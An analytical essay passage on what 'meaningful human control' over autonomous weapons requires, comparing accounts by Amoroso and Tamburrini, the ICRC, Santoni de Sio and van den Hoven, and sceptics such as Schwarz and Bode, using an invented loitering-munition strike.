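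The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks a conscientious commander can avoid the problem of accountability by using autonomous weapons only where they can tell that killing would be permissible. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this takes a great deal of knowledge. They use a test from Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it wouldn't occur without that order. To know that they meet this test, commanders must know that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind. They can't be confident of this in a crowded place that changes quickly. After a disaster, commanders could plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

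The levels of control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, run from the most human control to the least:

1. A person picks the targets and starts every attack.
2. Software offers several possible targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks a target, and a person has to approve it before the attack.
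4. Software picks and attacks targets while a person watches, with the power to overrule it or abort.
5. Software picks and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, and nobody is involved after that.

The default is level 1 or 2. Less human control than that requires an exception that states have agreed on for particular weapons and uses. Each exception is an if-then rule about the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. For example, level 4 is enough if a system only defends against objects such as incoming missiles and operates in a well-structured setting. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm counts in favour of more control because it makes the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

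Level 3 may be enough for deliberate targeting, because people have already chosen the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has happened since to make the attack unlawful. It may also be enough against people, or vehicles with people inside, in places such as deserts and the high seas where no civilians are present. Somebody would still check whether the enemy was wounded or out of the fight. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the limits on time and space are so severe that the choice of target can clearly be traced to a person.

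Small changes in the wording of these rules can change which weapons they allow. The earlier version by Amoroso and Tamburrini allowed level 4 for the defence of sites and vehicles with people in them. That wording could cover a sentry gun that fires at people approaching a base. The later version restricts level 4 to systems that defend only against objects, which excludes the gun.

Formal power to approve or veto isn't sufficient at any level. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require systems to give operators understandable information and explain why the software recommends a target, and operators to be trained in how the systems fail. They are especially doubtful about level 4. As weapons become faster, a supervisor may be unable to use the veto in practice, and automation bias gets worse when a person's only task is to overrule choices a machine has already made.

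### The argument from dignity

The demand that a moral agent decide rests on an argument about dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini take their version from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who develops an idea of Thomas Nagel's. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Even in war, people must treat those they fight as persons.
2. Killing someone is compatible with treating them as a person only if some person decides that they should die.
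3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no person decides this about whoever the weapon kills.
4. Killing someone with such a weapon therefore fails to treat them as a person.

Burri objects that a robot following its algorithms isn't being disrespectful, just as a lion hunting its prey isn't being inconsiderate. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. One could also answer that the complaint is about the people who use the weapon. Unlike the lion, the robot is sent by people, and they can fail to respect someone even if the robot is incapable of respect or disrespect.

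The second step is harder to defend. If it means that someone has to decide about each individual, then gunners who shell a trench act wrongly, because they don't know who is in it. It might instead mean only that someone has to decide to attack a group, such as the soldiers in that trench, knowing that some of them will die. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the soldiers at a particular base has made that kind of decision too, even if the weapon determines which of them it hits. Anyone who wants to rule out the autonomous weapon but allow the artillery needs a requirement between these two. Perhaps a person must choose a particular target in a particular place, and not just a description that anyone might fit.

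None of this requires a decision at the moment of attack. The commander who approved the compound as the F-16 pilot's target had already decided to attack whoever was inside, and nothing in the argument implies that this decision stops being valid after take-off. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask that decisions over life and death be traceable to human intentions, and they accept that some limited kinds of autonomous targeting can meet this condition.

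There is still a case for deciding late. A soldier who is fighting at noon may be trying to surrender by 12:30, and if the attack will go ahead whatever he does, that is arguably disrespectful in itself. But this is a reason to keep the decision open for as long as possible, which is a separate requirement from having a person make it. A shell in flight doesn't keep the decision open either.

The dignity argument also supports only part of the view that a person must judge each attack. An uncrewed radar has no dignity, so an attack on one raises the issue only if people are nearby. Where the argument does apply, formal approval isn't enough, because an officer who approves a strike without reading the file has hardly acknowledged the person who will die.

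### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches similar conclusions, mainly on legal grounds. Its president told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that no weapon or technology should take the fighting of wars out of human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026). The ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), gives the details but does not cover ethics or accountability.

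On this view, the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and can't delegate this to a machine. Users of an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will strike, so they must assess every strike it might make anywhere in its area while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks people can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

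This is a little more permissive than the rule Roff and Moyes propose, because a user could in principle judge several strikes in advance. But the limits would be tight. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all others, the treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, scale and area of operation. Armed forces could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

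Much current practice already looks like this. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and almost always with an operator who can step in. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, are an obvious exception.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a clause banning systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile otherwise represents people. A target profile is the pattern, such as a shape or heat signature, that sets off an attack. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of unlawful killing, since people can be wounded or surrender just before the strike. It also worries that police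 forces might use them and armed groups might acquire them.

Another clause would allow the remaining weapons to strike only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Many other objects are lawful targets only while an armed force uses them. A bus carrying troops may be a civilian object again by the time the weapon strikes, but a tank is very unlikely to become one.

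The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people wouldn't stop autonomous weapons from killing them. A weapon that recognises and attacks tanks will kill their crews, and the proposed wording seems to allow this because the weapon's target profile represents a tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini put vehicles with people inside in the same category as people on foot, which fits the dignity argument better. The ICRC's distinction is easier to apply, because a legal reviewer can find out what a profile represents without knowing who will be inside the target.

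Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule is also stricter. They criticised an earlier ICRC position, from 2021, for leaving too much undecided outside its two bans. Under their model, a new kind of weapon would need control at level 1 or 2 until states agreed otherwise, so no government could exploit a gap in the list of prohibitions.

### One attack or several?

In the hypothetical strike, the commander approved a 40-minute search by a single munition. If the munition destroys itself on impact, there will be at most one explosion, so the strike may seem to be a single attack that the commander has judged.

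But the commander's approval covers every vehicle the munition might hit. Suppose two vehicles of the right type enter the area, one on an empty road and the other next to a crowded bus stop. Hitting the first could be proportionate, while hitting the second could be a crime. Each possible strike needs a separate judgement, even though only one will happen. On the ICRC's approach, the commander should have made both judgements before the launch, or set limits that ruled out a strike by the bus stop.

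Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss two cases that help to classify the munition. In one, an operator identifies a line of enemy tanks and fires several missiles, which coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. The decision was clearly human, because a person chose the tanks. In the other case, the operator marks out a "kill box" and lets Brimstone, a British missile, search for a target inside it. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this borderline, but they think a link between the operator and the target is missing, because the missile appears to choose the target.

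The loitering munition is further from human control than Brimstone. Brimstone can't loiter, so its operator has to believe that the box already contains a target or else waste the missile. The operator in the invented strike can release the loitering munition in the hope that a target will turn up. This is level 5, and 40 minutes is not a severe limit.

One attack can include several targets, so counting targets doesn't show how many attacks there are. A more useful test is whether the same reasons would justify every strike the weapon might make. They probably would on a closed military road, where one judgement could cover the whole search, but not in a market town. This test depends on what the commander knows, which a commander in a hurry may overestimate. But it prevents an army from treating many attacks as one by writing a broader order.

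The reviews of the software's 80 nominations have a similar weakness. They are at level 3, because software picks the targets and people approve them. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this level for deliberate targeting because people have already chosen the target during planning. Here, software made the first choice, and the lawyer and commander have an average of six minutes to do the thinking that planners would normally have done. The ICRC's limits don't apply, because its position paper excludes decision-support systems.

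### Crewed aircraft and artillery

Many ordinary weapons also fail a strict version of this standard. Horowitz and Scharre raise this objection to a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots. The statement requires a commander to be fully aware of the target area, be able to react to any change since the attack was planned, have time to deliberate, and be able to call off the attack quickly.

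Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have used weapons without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that some weapons, such as a thrown rock, could never be called back once released. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. At least 30 countries have systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets under the supervision of operators who don't approve each shot. A standard that soldiers have rarely or never met does little to show what is new about autonomous weapons.

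It can also be hard to say whose judgement should count. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the raid, and each soldier decides whether to shoot. The soldiers know the most about the person in front of them but may have only a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a fighter, while the commanders have time to think but can't see into the room.

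The standard could be defended as an ideal that armies should come closer to when they can, but an ideal can only guide improvements, and a prohibition needs a minimum. The duty to take precautions already works somewhat like an ideal, since it requires only what is feasible. Artillery would then fall short of the standard without being unlawful, but a military could say the same about its loitering munitions.

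A bolder reply is that the older practices are deficient too, and armed forces have sometimes agreed. An earlier version of the Brimstone missile could only select its own targets, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person choose the target with a laser. This is good evidence that a military can value human selection enough to modify a weapon for it. But it doesn't show that all unobserved fire is wrong, and few governments would sign a treaty that outlawed most of their artillery.

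Supporters can also point out that human crews can notice something unexpected and stop an attack. A pilot in clear weather may see children in the compound, whom nobody mentioned in the briefing, and turn back. An artillery observer may stop the firing after the first shell. A munition responds only to the features its designers chose, and it can't refuse an order. The difference is real but depends on the circumstances. The F-16 pilot above the clouds can't see the target, while someone with an autonomous munition's camera feed and a working abort button might notice a good deal.

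The artillery comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the gunners' information has much less time to go out of date. If a shell is in the air for one minute, a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can move one kilometre before the shell lands, compared with 40 kilometres during the munition's 40-minute search.

These replies support a more modest standard than full awareness and a constant ability to abort. An identifiable person must have considered the specific target recently enough for the facts still to hold. The F-16 strike can meet this standard because a commander studied and approved the compound, which cannot move. But this commander may be well above the tactical level, so Roff and Moyes would have to relax their rule about where judgement takes place, at least for fixed targets. The standard still excludes a weapon sent to look for something that nobody has considered,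 unless its limits are so narrow that the earlier judgement covers whatever it finds.

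## The view that control means responding to human reasons

On the third view, people have control over an attack if a good reason not to attack would have stopped it, and lack control if it would have gone ahead anyway. They can therefore have control even when nobody is watching, and signing the file does not give them control, however many of them sign. Supporters of distributed control look instead at the work of the whole staff, while supporters of the stricter view look for one person's judgement of the attack.

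Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, worked this idea out in detail in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wanted an account that engineers could use as a design requirement.

### From responsible people to responsive systems

This view builds on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are morally responsible for their everyday actions. On this theory, people can be responsible for an action even if everything they do has causes, as long as they have "guidance control" over it. Whether they have guidance control depends on the process in them that led to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism.

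The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a broad enough range of situations it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic man fails this condition if he sees somebody in trouble in the street and knows he ought to help but can't make himself go outside. The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of this. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance and can't blame the coin. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well but fails the ownership condition because the reasons are somebody else's.

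Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond one person's mind. When a commander attacks through analysts, software and a munition, all of them are part of the system that has to respond to reasons. The machine itself doesn't need moral understanding. A munition can't understand an order to stop, but together with a radio link and an attentive operator it can respond to one.

They give the example of a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 percent more fuel than there is. A crew that knows about the error can still tell how much fuel is left, but a new crew that hasn't been told can't. Control also depends on the surroundings. An automated car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control on a road with separate lanes. Planners do something similar when they send a munition only to a road that civilians can't enter.

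### The two conditions

The first condition, tracking, requires a system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Adding devices or layers of software between a person and the final effect doesn't weaken this requirement.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In that theory, a true belief is knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For example, a viewer sees Roger Federer reach match point in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. Federer had won, but the channel was showing the previous year's final because of rain. The viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so the belief isn't knowledge.

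Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a method for finding out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks the presence of children if it would report them when they were there and not when they weren't. A method that always reports "no children" is correct whenever there are none, but it doesn't track anything. Good results can therefore hide a failure of tracking, as they did with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well by detecting snow, which happened to be in most of the wolf pictures. Tracking doesn't have to be perfect, and how reliable a system has to be depends on its purpose.

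*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies, divides tracking into two parts, and a system can fail at either. World-tracking means representing the relevant facts accurately enough for the task, and reason-tracking means responding to the values, purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible.

The second condition is tracing. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who

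- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold these effects against them, given their role.

The same person has to meet both requirements, but not necessarily at the moment of the attack. A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions when the car crashes, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. In the same way, a commander may be responsible for what a munition does after the last chance to influence it.

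Tracing fails when knowledge and responsibility end up with different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Everyone may mean well, but the weapon is still outside meaningful human control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* similarly points out that people can remain "in the loop" or legally liable but be unable to steer the system.

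They disagree with Roorda for the same reason. He thinks NATO's targeting procedures can keep autonomous weapons under control. They agree with him that control doesn't require a person close to the attack in space or time. But a procedure can require a general to understand a weapon without making that understanding possible. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. The list includes its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law where it would be used, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained. They doubt that commanders can currently assess all this.

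It's harder to say how to verify that a system meets the conditions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) attempts this for partly automated cars by combining measurements of how people drive with questionnaires about how much control they feel. Armed forces could do something similar in exercises. But an officer's feeling of control is weak evidence, since the overconfident commanders in the example above would also feel in control.

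### Nearer and more remote reasons

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to make the choice more orderly with a scale that ranks reasons by their distance from the system's behaviour. A near reason, such as a driver's intention to brake now, is close to the behaviour in time and explains it in detail. A plan to get home safely is more remote and covers many turns and changes of speed. Traffic law and a society's general values are more remote still. Different people typically hold these reasons, from the driver at one end to legislators and the public at the other.

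Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the scale with a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to the driver's near reasons, and would have stopped in time if he had braked. But it didn't respond to his plan to arrive alive, because it missed the lorry and didn't slow down and pull over after he ignored several warnings to take the wheel. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control. A car that detects an inattentive driver and stops is more autonomous than the Tesla was, but does more of what the driver wants.

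Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple rule for such a car: follow the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more remote one. In one of their stories, a driver called John comes across an accident and tries to accelerate past it. The car overrides him, pulls over and tells him to help, because the duty to rescue is more remote than his wish to get home. They don't insist on this rule, and note that a society might prefer one that leaves drivers more freedom.

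In the invented strike, the reasons might run as follows:

1. The operator intends to release the munition now.
2. The commander plans to keep ammunition from reaching the front.
3. The government wants to win without drawing in a neighbouring country, and its rules of engagement reflect this.
4. The law of armed conflict protects civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight.

A weapon could respond perfectly to the first reason and not at all to the others. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* why this is a particular danger with machines. Human subordinates learn the remote reasons through training, shared habits and conversation, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. An AI system has no such background, so somebody has to write the reasons down beforehand in a form that the system can follow and people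 can later inspect.

Baum and colleagues' proposal to extend mission command to machines has the same problem. The person in charge would set rules, values and the conditions under which the system must stop and ask, then review what it did and improve the instructions for the next round. Their main example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of emails an hour. If it sends a tactless reply, its owner can apologise and correct the instructions. Reviewing a military strike may improve the next one, but it cannot help anyone killed by mistake in the first.

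### Planning and design as one problem

In 2021, Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology, proposed combining this account with Ekelhof's. He treats control as one problem with two levels. At the operational level, the military chooses targets, estimates harm and decides which weapon to use. At the design level, engineers build a weapon that responds to the relevant people's reasons and whose behaviour they can trace.

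Each level depends on the other. Planners can't sensibly choose a weapon without knowing how it will behave, and a careful plan is of little use if the weapon departs from it. Engineers can't make a weapon respond to the right reasons unless planners tell them what the missions, legal limits and rules of engagement will be. Umbrello therefore wants planners to help design the weapons.

He uses the two levels to work out why an autonomous weapon killed civilians. If the deaths were within the number planners had lawfully accepted, the plan explains them. If the weapon killed more people than that, investigators should ask whether its designers had made it responsive enough to the planners' intentions. If they hadn't, it wasn't under meaningful human control, and nobody should have deployed it.

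Umbrello concludes that even "full" autonomy is unproblematic when both levels work as they should, but much of the difficulty is getting them to do so. He bases his operational level on the F-16 mission against a fixed compound, and he admits that it may not be enough for dynamic engagements, especially by weapons on the ground. He hopes that better design can make up the difference. Planners and engineers who talk to each other will certainly avoid some mistakes, but they still won't know which vehicle will drive into the area in half an hour.

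### The invented strike with one fact changed

In the invented strike, the munition would have behaved differently if its users had chosen another type of vehicle, area or length of time. It therefore tracks the reasons that whoever made these choices had at launch. This person may be the commander, or a planner whose settings the commander approved without much thought. The munition tracks the purpose behind the choices less well. If the commander wants to stop ammunition from being delivered, an empty lorry that has broken down isn't worth a munition, but the weapon will attack it anyway. It tracks the law only as far as the settings already reflect it.

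The behaviour traces to the commander if the commander understands, or could reasonably have found out, what the munition tends to confuse and what else might be in the area. Because the commander only has to be "in a position to understand" this, leaving the manual unread is no way to escape responsibility. But the army must provide a manual, training and enough time. If it provides none of these, the engineers may be the only people who understand the munition, and they may not think of the attack as theirs. It is also hard to trace the behaviour to the operator who releases the munition, because the operator has received only an approval and a set of parameters.

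Suppose first that the area is a closed military road, that only the enemy has vehicles of this type, and that the commander has had proper training. Both conditions seem to hold. The munition can't recognise many morally important facts, but none of them is likely to come up.

Now suppose that a school bus enters the area and the munition can't tell it from the target. It attacks the bus, although everyone in the chain of command had an overwhelming reason not to. This is a failure of world-tracking. If buses could easily get into the area, the system already failed the condition at launch, whether or not a bus came, so an army can't show that it had control by pointing out that nothing went wrong.

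Only some of the possible repairs involve the munition. Engineers could give it a better sensor. Soldiers could block the road to buses, or an observer could watch the entrance and tell the operator to abort if a bus approached. With the observer, the munition still can't recognize the bus, but the system as a whole responds to it. Tracing depends on what people knew. If the commander knew about the confusion and launched anyway, the attack traces to the commander. If only the engineers knew, and they didn't consider the weapon's use their responsibility, it may trace to nobody.

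In another variation, no bus appears, but the rules of engagement change ten minutes after launch. The enemy has begun to use these vehicles to evacuate the wounded, and headquarters forbids attacks on them. The munition identifies the vehicles as accurately as before, but it is still responding to reasons the commander had at launch and no longer has. This is a failure of reason-tracking, and a better camera wouldn't help unless it could also recognise an evacuation.

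A radio link might help, depending on how quickly the organisation passes on orders. If the new order takes 15 minutes to reach the operator, 15 minutes of the search remain in which to call the munition off. If it takes 35 minutes, the search will be over before the order arrives, so the link is useless. Inspecting the weapon would not reveal this weakness, because it is in the chain of command. Without a link, the only protection is to make the search shorter.

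The change of rules needn't affect tracing. A trained commander who released a munition that nobody could recall knew that orders might change after the release, and can answer for taking that risk. A person can therefore be clearly responsible for the attack even though it was outside meaningful human control, since the account requires both tracking and tracing.

This casts some doubt on Wood's claim that people can control a weapon they can't recall by restricting it beforehand. The reasons account allows for such weapons, but only where neither the facts nor the reasons are likely to change in ways that matter before the weapon stops.

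### Conflicting reasons

The reasons of the commander, the state and the law may conflict. A commander may want to destroy a bridge to protect the troops, while the government wants to keep it for use after the war. The law would permit either, and no munition can respond to both wishes.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that nobody can determine in advance whose reasons a system should track, and that this depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. A system may be under meaningful human control without following its operator if it sufficiently tracks the reasons of others, such as designers or legislators. People who agree on the tracking condition can therefore disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it, because they disagree about which norms the weapon should follow.

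That's a fair answer from a philosophical theory, but a regulator still has to decide which reasons should prevail. The scale of reasons helps only a little. The commander's plan is nearer to the attack than the law is, but the law and the government's war aims are both remote, and distance doesn't determine which should prevail. Armed forces are better placed than most organisations to decide, because they already rank reasons. A superior's order normally overrides a subordinate's plan, and the law limits what any superior may order. With this ranking added, the account clearly implies that the weapon should spare the bridge. But the ranking comes from military and legal institutions, not from the theory of control.

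### Many people who each understand a part

An investigation may also trace an attack to 40 people, each of whom understood a small part of it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, interprets it as designed for systems that involve many people, and as satisfied when the two conditions hold for some of those people. But different people's partial knowledge can't be combined to meet the tracing condition. If one person understands the weapon, another knows the area and a third expects to be blamed, nobody meets the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the system isn't under meaningful human control.

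The condition requires an understanding of what the weapon can do and what its use may cause, so it can be met even if no one person understands every part of a complex weapon. A commander doesn't have to read the code. He or she has to know that a munition may confuse a bus with a lorry, but can leave the reason to the engineers.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people must rely on others. A pilot depends on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, but has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft will let him act as he should. Designers have a matching duty to make such checks possible. If the pilot met his duty and the aircraft still failed, responsibility may trace back to someone earlier in the process.

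This works better for the munition than for the nominating software. Engineers can test a sensor and give the commander a list of its typical mistakes. It may be much harder to give a reviewer a useful understanding of why the software listed a particular person or building, when the answer depends on data from many sources. How to divide blame among people who each contributed only a part is a separate problem.

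### Organisations with bad aims

A ruthless army could build weapons that respond precisely to its reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the law of armed conflict but uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They say both conditions hold, since the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable. Meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

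This reply sensibly keeps control separate from goodness, since a murderer with a rifle has control over the rifle. But it fits poorly with the wording of the tracking condition, which was supposed to concern the *moral* reasons *relevant* in the circumstances. Here the wish to win by unlawful means seems to count as one of those reasons.

The difficulty comes from two meanings of "reason". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that actually counts for or against the act. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the account should require systems to track normative reasons. The unlawful attack would then fail the tracking condition, because the weapon did not respond to the strong reasons against it.

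Both readings have awkward implications. If motivating reasons are enough, a state could truthfully say that its atrocities were under meaningful human control. If only normative reasons count, a commander who planned an atrocity, chose the weapon and got the intended result didn't have meaningful control over the attack, even though the commander should stand trial for it. The first reading suits a court deciding whom to convict, while the second suits a treaty meant to prevent unlawful attacks.

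### What the control is for

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, thinks that this sort of disagreement is to be expected. People ask who should exercise control, and when, without first asking why they want it. She distinguishes five purposes, which call for different arrangements:

- **Safety and precision.** A person might notice that a supposed fighter is carrying a carpet and not a rocket launcher. Whether people should make the final decision, supervise or only control deployment depends entirely on what works best in practice.
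- **Responsibility and accountability.** The person could be at various points in the system's life. Even an arbitrary choice of person may do, provided that it is clear.
- **Morality and dignity.** On most accounts of dignity, a person must be the last link in the chain that leads to someone's death.
- **Democratic engagement and consent.** Those whom the system affects need to understand it well enough to agree to its use or challenge its results.
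- **Institutional stability.** Sometimes the aim is public trust, and the appearance of control may be enough.

The purpose also determines what people need to know. For safety, a user may only need to know when not to trust the system. Someone who has to predict how it will behave in a new place may need to know about its training data. A person who will bear responsibility needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about whether to use it.

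For the invented strike, these purposes support different choices. If tests showed that a better sensor would prevent more mistakes than the commander's review does, safety would favour spending the money on the sensor. Responsibility would favour a named, properly trained commander, whom the sensor can't replace. Dignity would require someone to make a decision after the munition has found its vehicle, even if this made the strike no safer.

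Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account began as a theory of responsibility and is strongest on that subject. Its tracking condition also adds a good deal on safety. The account does much less for dignity, because a munition on a closed road could meet both conditions without anyone having thought about the driver it kills.

Davidovic leaves open whether public trust is a good reason for human control. It is the easiest purpose to serve. An army could have a lawyer and a commander spend six minutes reviewing each nominated target because this reassures the public, and outsiders would see little difference if the reviews never stopped a strike.

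## The view that institutions leave human control in name only

Sceptics suspect that much of what militaries call human control reassures the public but makes little difference to outcomes, even though people hold the posts, sign the approvals and press the switches. Two different claims can lead to this conclusion. The first is that people inside military institutions never had the control that the phrase "meaningful human control" implies. The second is that AI is removing control they did have.

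The claim that nobody ever had control is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is taking it away, because AI can't take away control that officers and soldiers never had. A sceptic can hold both only by treating control as a matter of degree, so that armies always gave people less of it than they said and software now leaves them with even less. Elke Schwarz takes roughly this position in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She accepts that people in technologically advanced militaries have always worked inside systems too fast and complex for them to follow, and expects AI to make this much worse.

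The first claim is older than modern AI. Schwarz quotes Norbert Wiener, the mathematician and founder of cybernetics, who warned in the 1950s about organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods". Wiener thought that once people are used this way, it matters little that they are made of flesh and blood.

### The operator as part of the system

Schwarz objects to the common assumption that a weapon is a tool, which its user picks up for a purpose and then answers for. The assumption is reasonable for a rifle, but someone who works with targeting software learns about the battlefield largely through it, which affects what they notice and which actions occur to them. Schwarz uses the literary scholar Katherine Hayles's term "cognitive assemblage" for an arrangement in which people's decisions and machines' outputs keep influencing each other. The operator is one part of this arrangement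 and doesn't direct it from outside.

Schwarz explains why this matters morally using Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the same theory and extend the mechanism behind a decision to machines, but Schwarz draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She keeps the mechanism inside the person, who must know enough to foresee the likely outcome and must decide by their own process, without undue influence. A reviewer who thinks in terms of the software's scores and categories may feel in charge and still fail this condition.

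The word "undue" matters because maps, briefings and legal advice also shape how a commander thinks. Schwarz answers that an officer often can't find out why the software made its recommendation, and so can't tell when to resist it.

She also thinks only people can make decisions other than the obvious ones, such as sparing an enemy out of pity when the law would allow an attack. She fears that people who mostly choose among recommendations will lose this ability. Her evidence is largely general psychology and the stated aims of American military programmes. It gives reasons to expect a decline, but establishing one would require comparing officers before and after they started using the software.

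Ingvild Bode describes something similar, "distributed agency", in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). Bode thinks agency, the capacity to make choices and act, arises from the interaction between people and machines and belongs to neither alone. Distributed control, despite the similar name, is the view that control is spread among people.

Bode contrasts this with how American and British military planners talk about "human-machine teaming". They tend to assume that people stay in charge and that each side should do what it does best. Bode objects that giving part of a job to a machine changes the part left to the person. Someone who used to search for targets and now watches software do it has a different task, with new ways to fail, such as losing concentration. The machine's contribution also reflects human choices, since people designed the machine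 and labelled its data.

Bode is less pessimistic than Schwarz. She places ways of working on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more for the machine's. Militaries could map their own practices to see which way they are moving. She suggests that a shift towards the machine may matter less when software processes data than when it nominates targets.

### From the data to the deadline

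Software can reduce people's control without removing anyone's post or formal powers, so the second claim needs an explanation of how this happens. Schwarz and Bode describe pressures that arise at several points and can build on one another.

Software can only use what somebody has recorded in a form it can process. Schwarz points out that classification works fairly well for chairs, cats and birds but less well for enmity, friendship or identity. In the invented strike, the software might recognise a lorry easily but have no way to represent why its driver is there. The screen doesn't show the user what is missing from the data. Schwarz also mentions studies that found autonomous vehicle software was worse at recognising pedestrians with darker skin. A user who sees only the results would have trouble noticing that kind of error.

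Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, argues that these systems help to produce the categories they are said to detect. A tank exists independently of the software, but somebody has to decide what makes a person a "suspected fighter", perhaps whom they phone or how often they visit a certain house. The software then finds people who fit. Each match looks like a discovery about that person, but it may show only that the person meets a definition the military chose. If reviewers approve the matches and developers treat the approvals as confirmed cases, the next version of the software will learn from them and could score well in tests simply by reproducing earlier approvals.

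The software then affects which options people see. One of Schwarz's examples is the US Army's ATLAS programme, which develops targeting systems for ground vehicles. The system shows the crew a list of "objects of interest" without indicating whether they are hostile. A person formally makes every choice from the list, but may never consider an object that the software leaves off. Bode notes that decision-support systems can describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend what to do. When a system recommends an action, the officer has to think of the alternatives.

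It may also carry more authority than it deserves. Schwarz draws on an earlier book by Suchman about expert systems. People can't see into each other's heads, so they interpret others' actions by assuming sensible intentions behind them. They do the same with a machine whose workings they can't see, and easily come to treat it as the expert and themselves as the novice. Ilse Verdiesen's 2017 thesis, which Schwarz cites, found that military personnel in particular tend to attribute something like a mind to autonomous weapons.

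Speed makes it harder to correct these impressions. ATLAS was supposed to let crews find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they could manually, and Bode says that operators of some air-defence systems have only seconds to authorise fire. Under this kind of pressure, people rely on quick, automatic reasoning. Schwarz, citing Noel Sharkey, says that people who reason this way play down doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and overlook the absence of evidence they should expect to see. Experience could help operators intervene sensibly when the situation on the screen resembles one they remember, but frequent updates may change the software before they have learned how it fails.

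A system that predicts what people will do can make waiting seem dangerous even without a deadline. A shorter version of Schwarz's argument, published on the ICRC's blog as *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, suggests this could affect how militaries interpret "necessity" and "imminence" when they justify lethal force.

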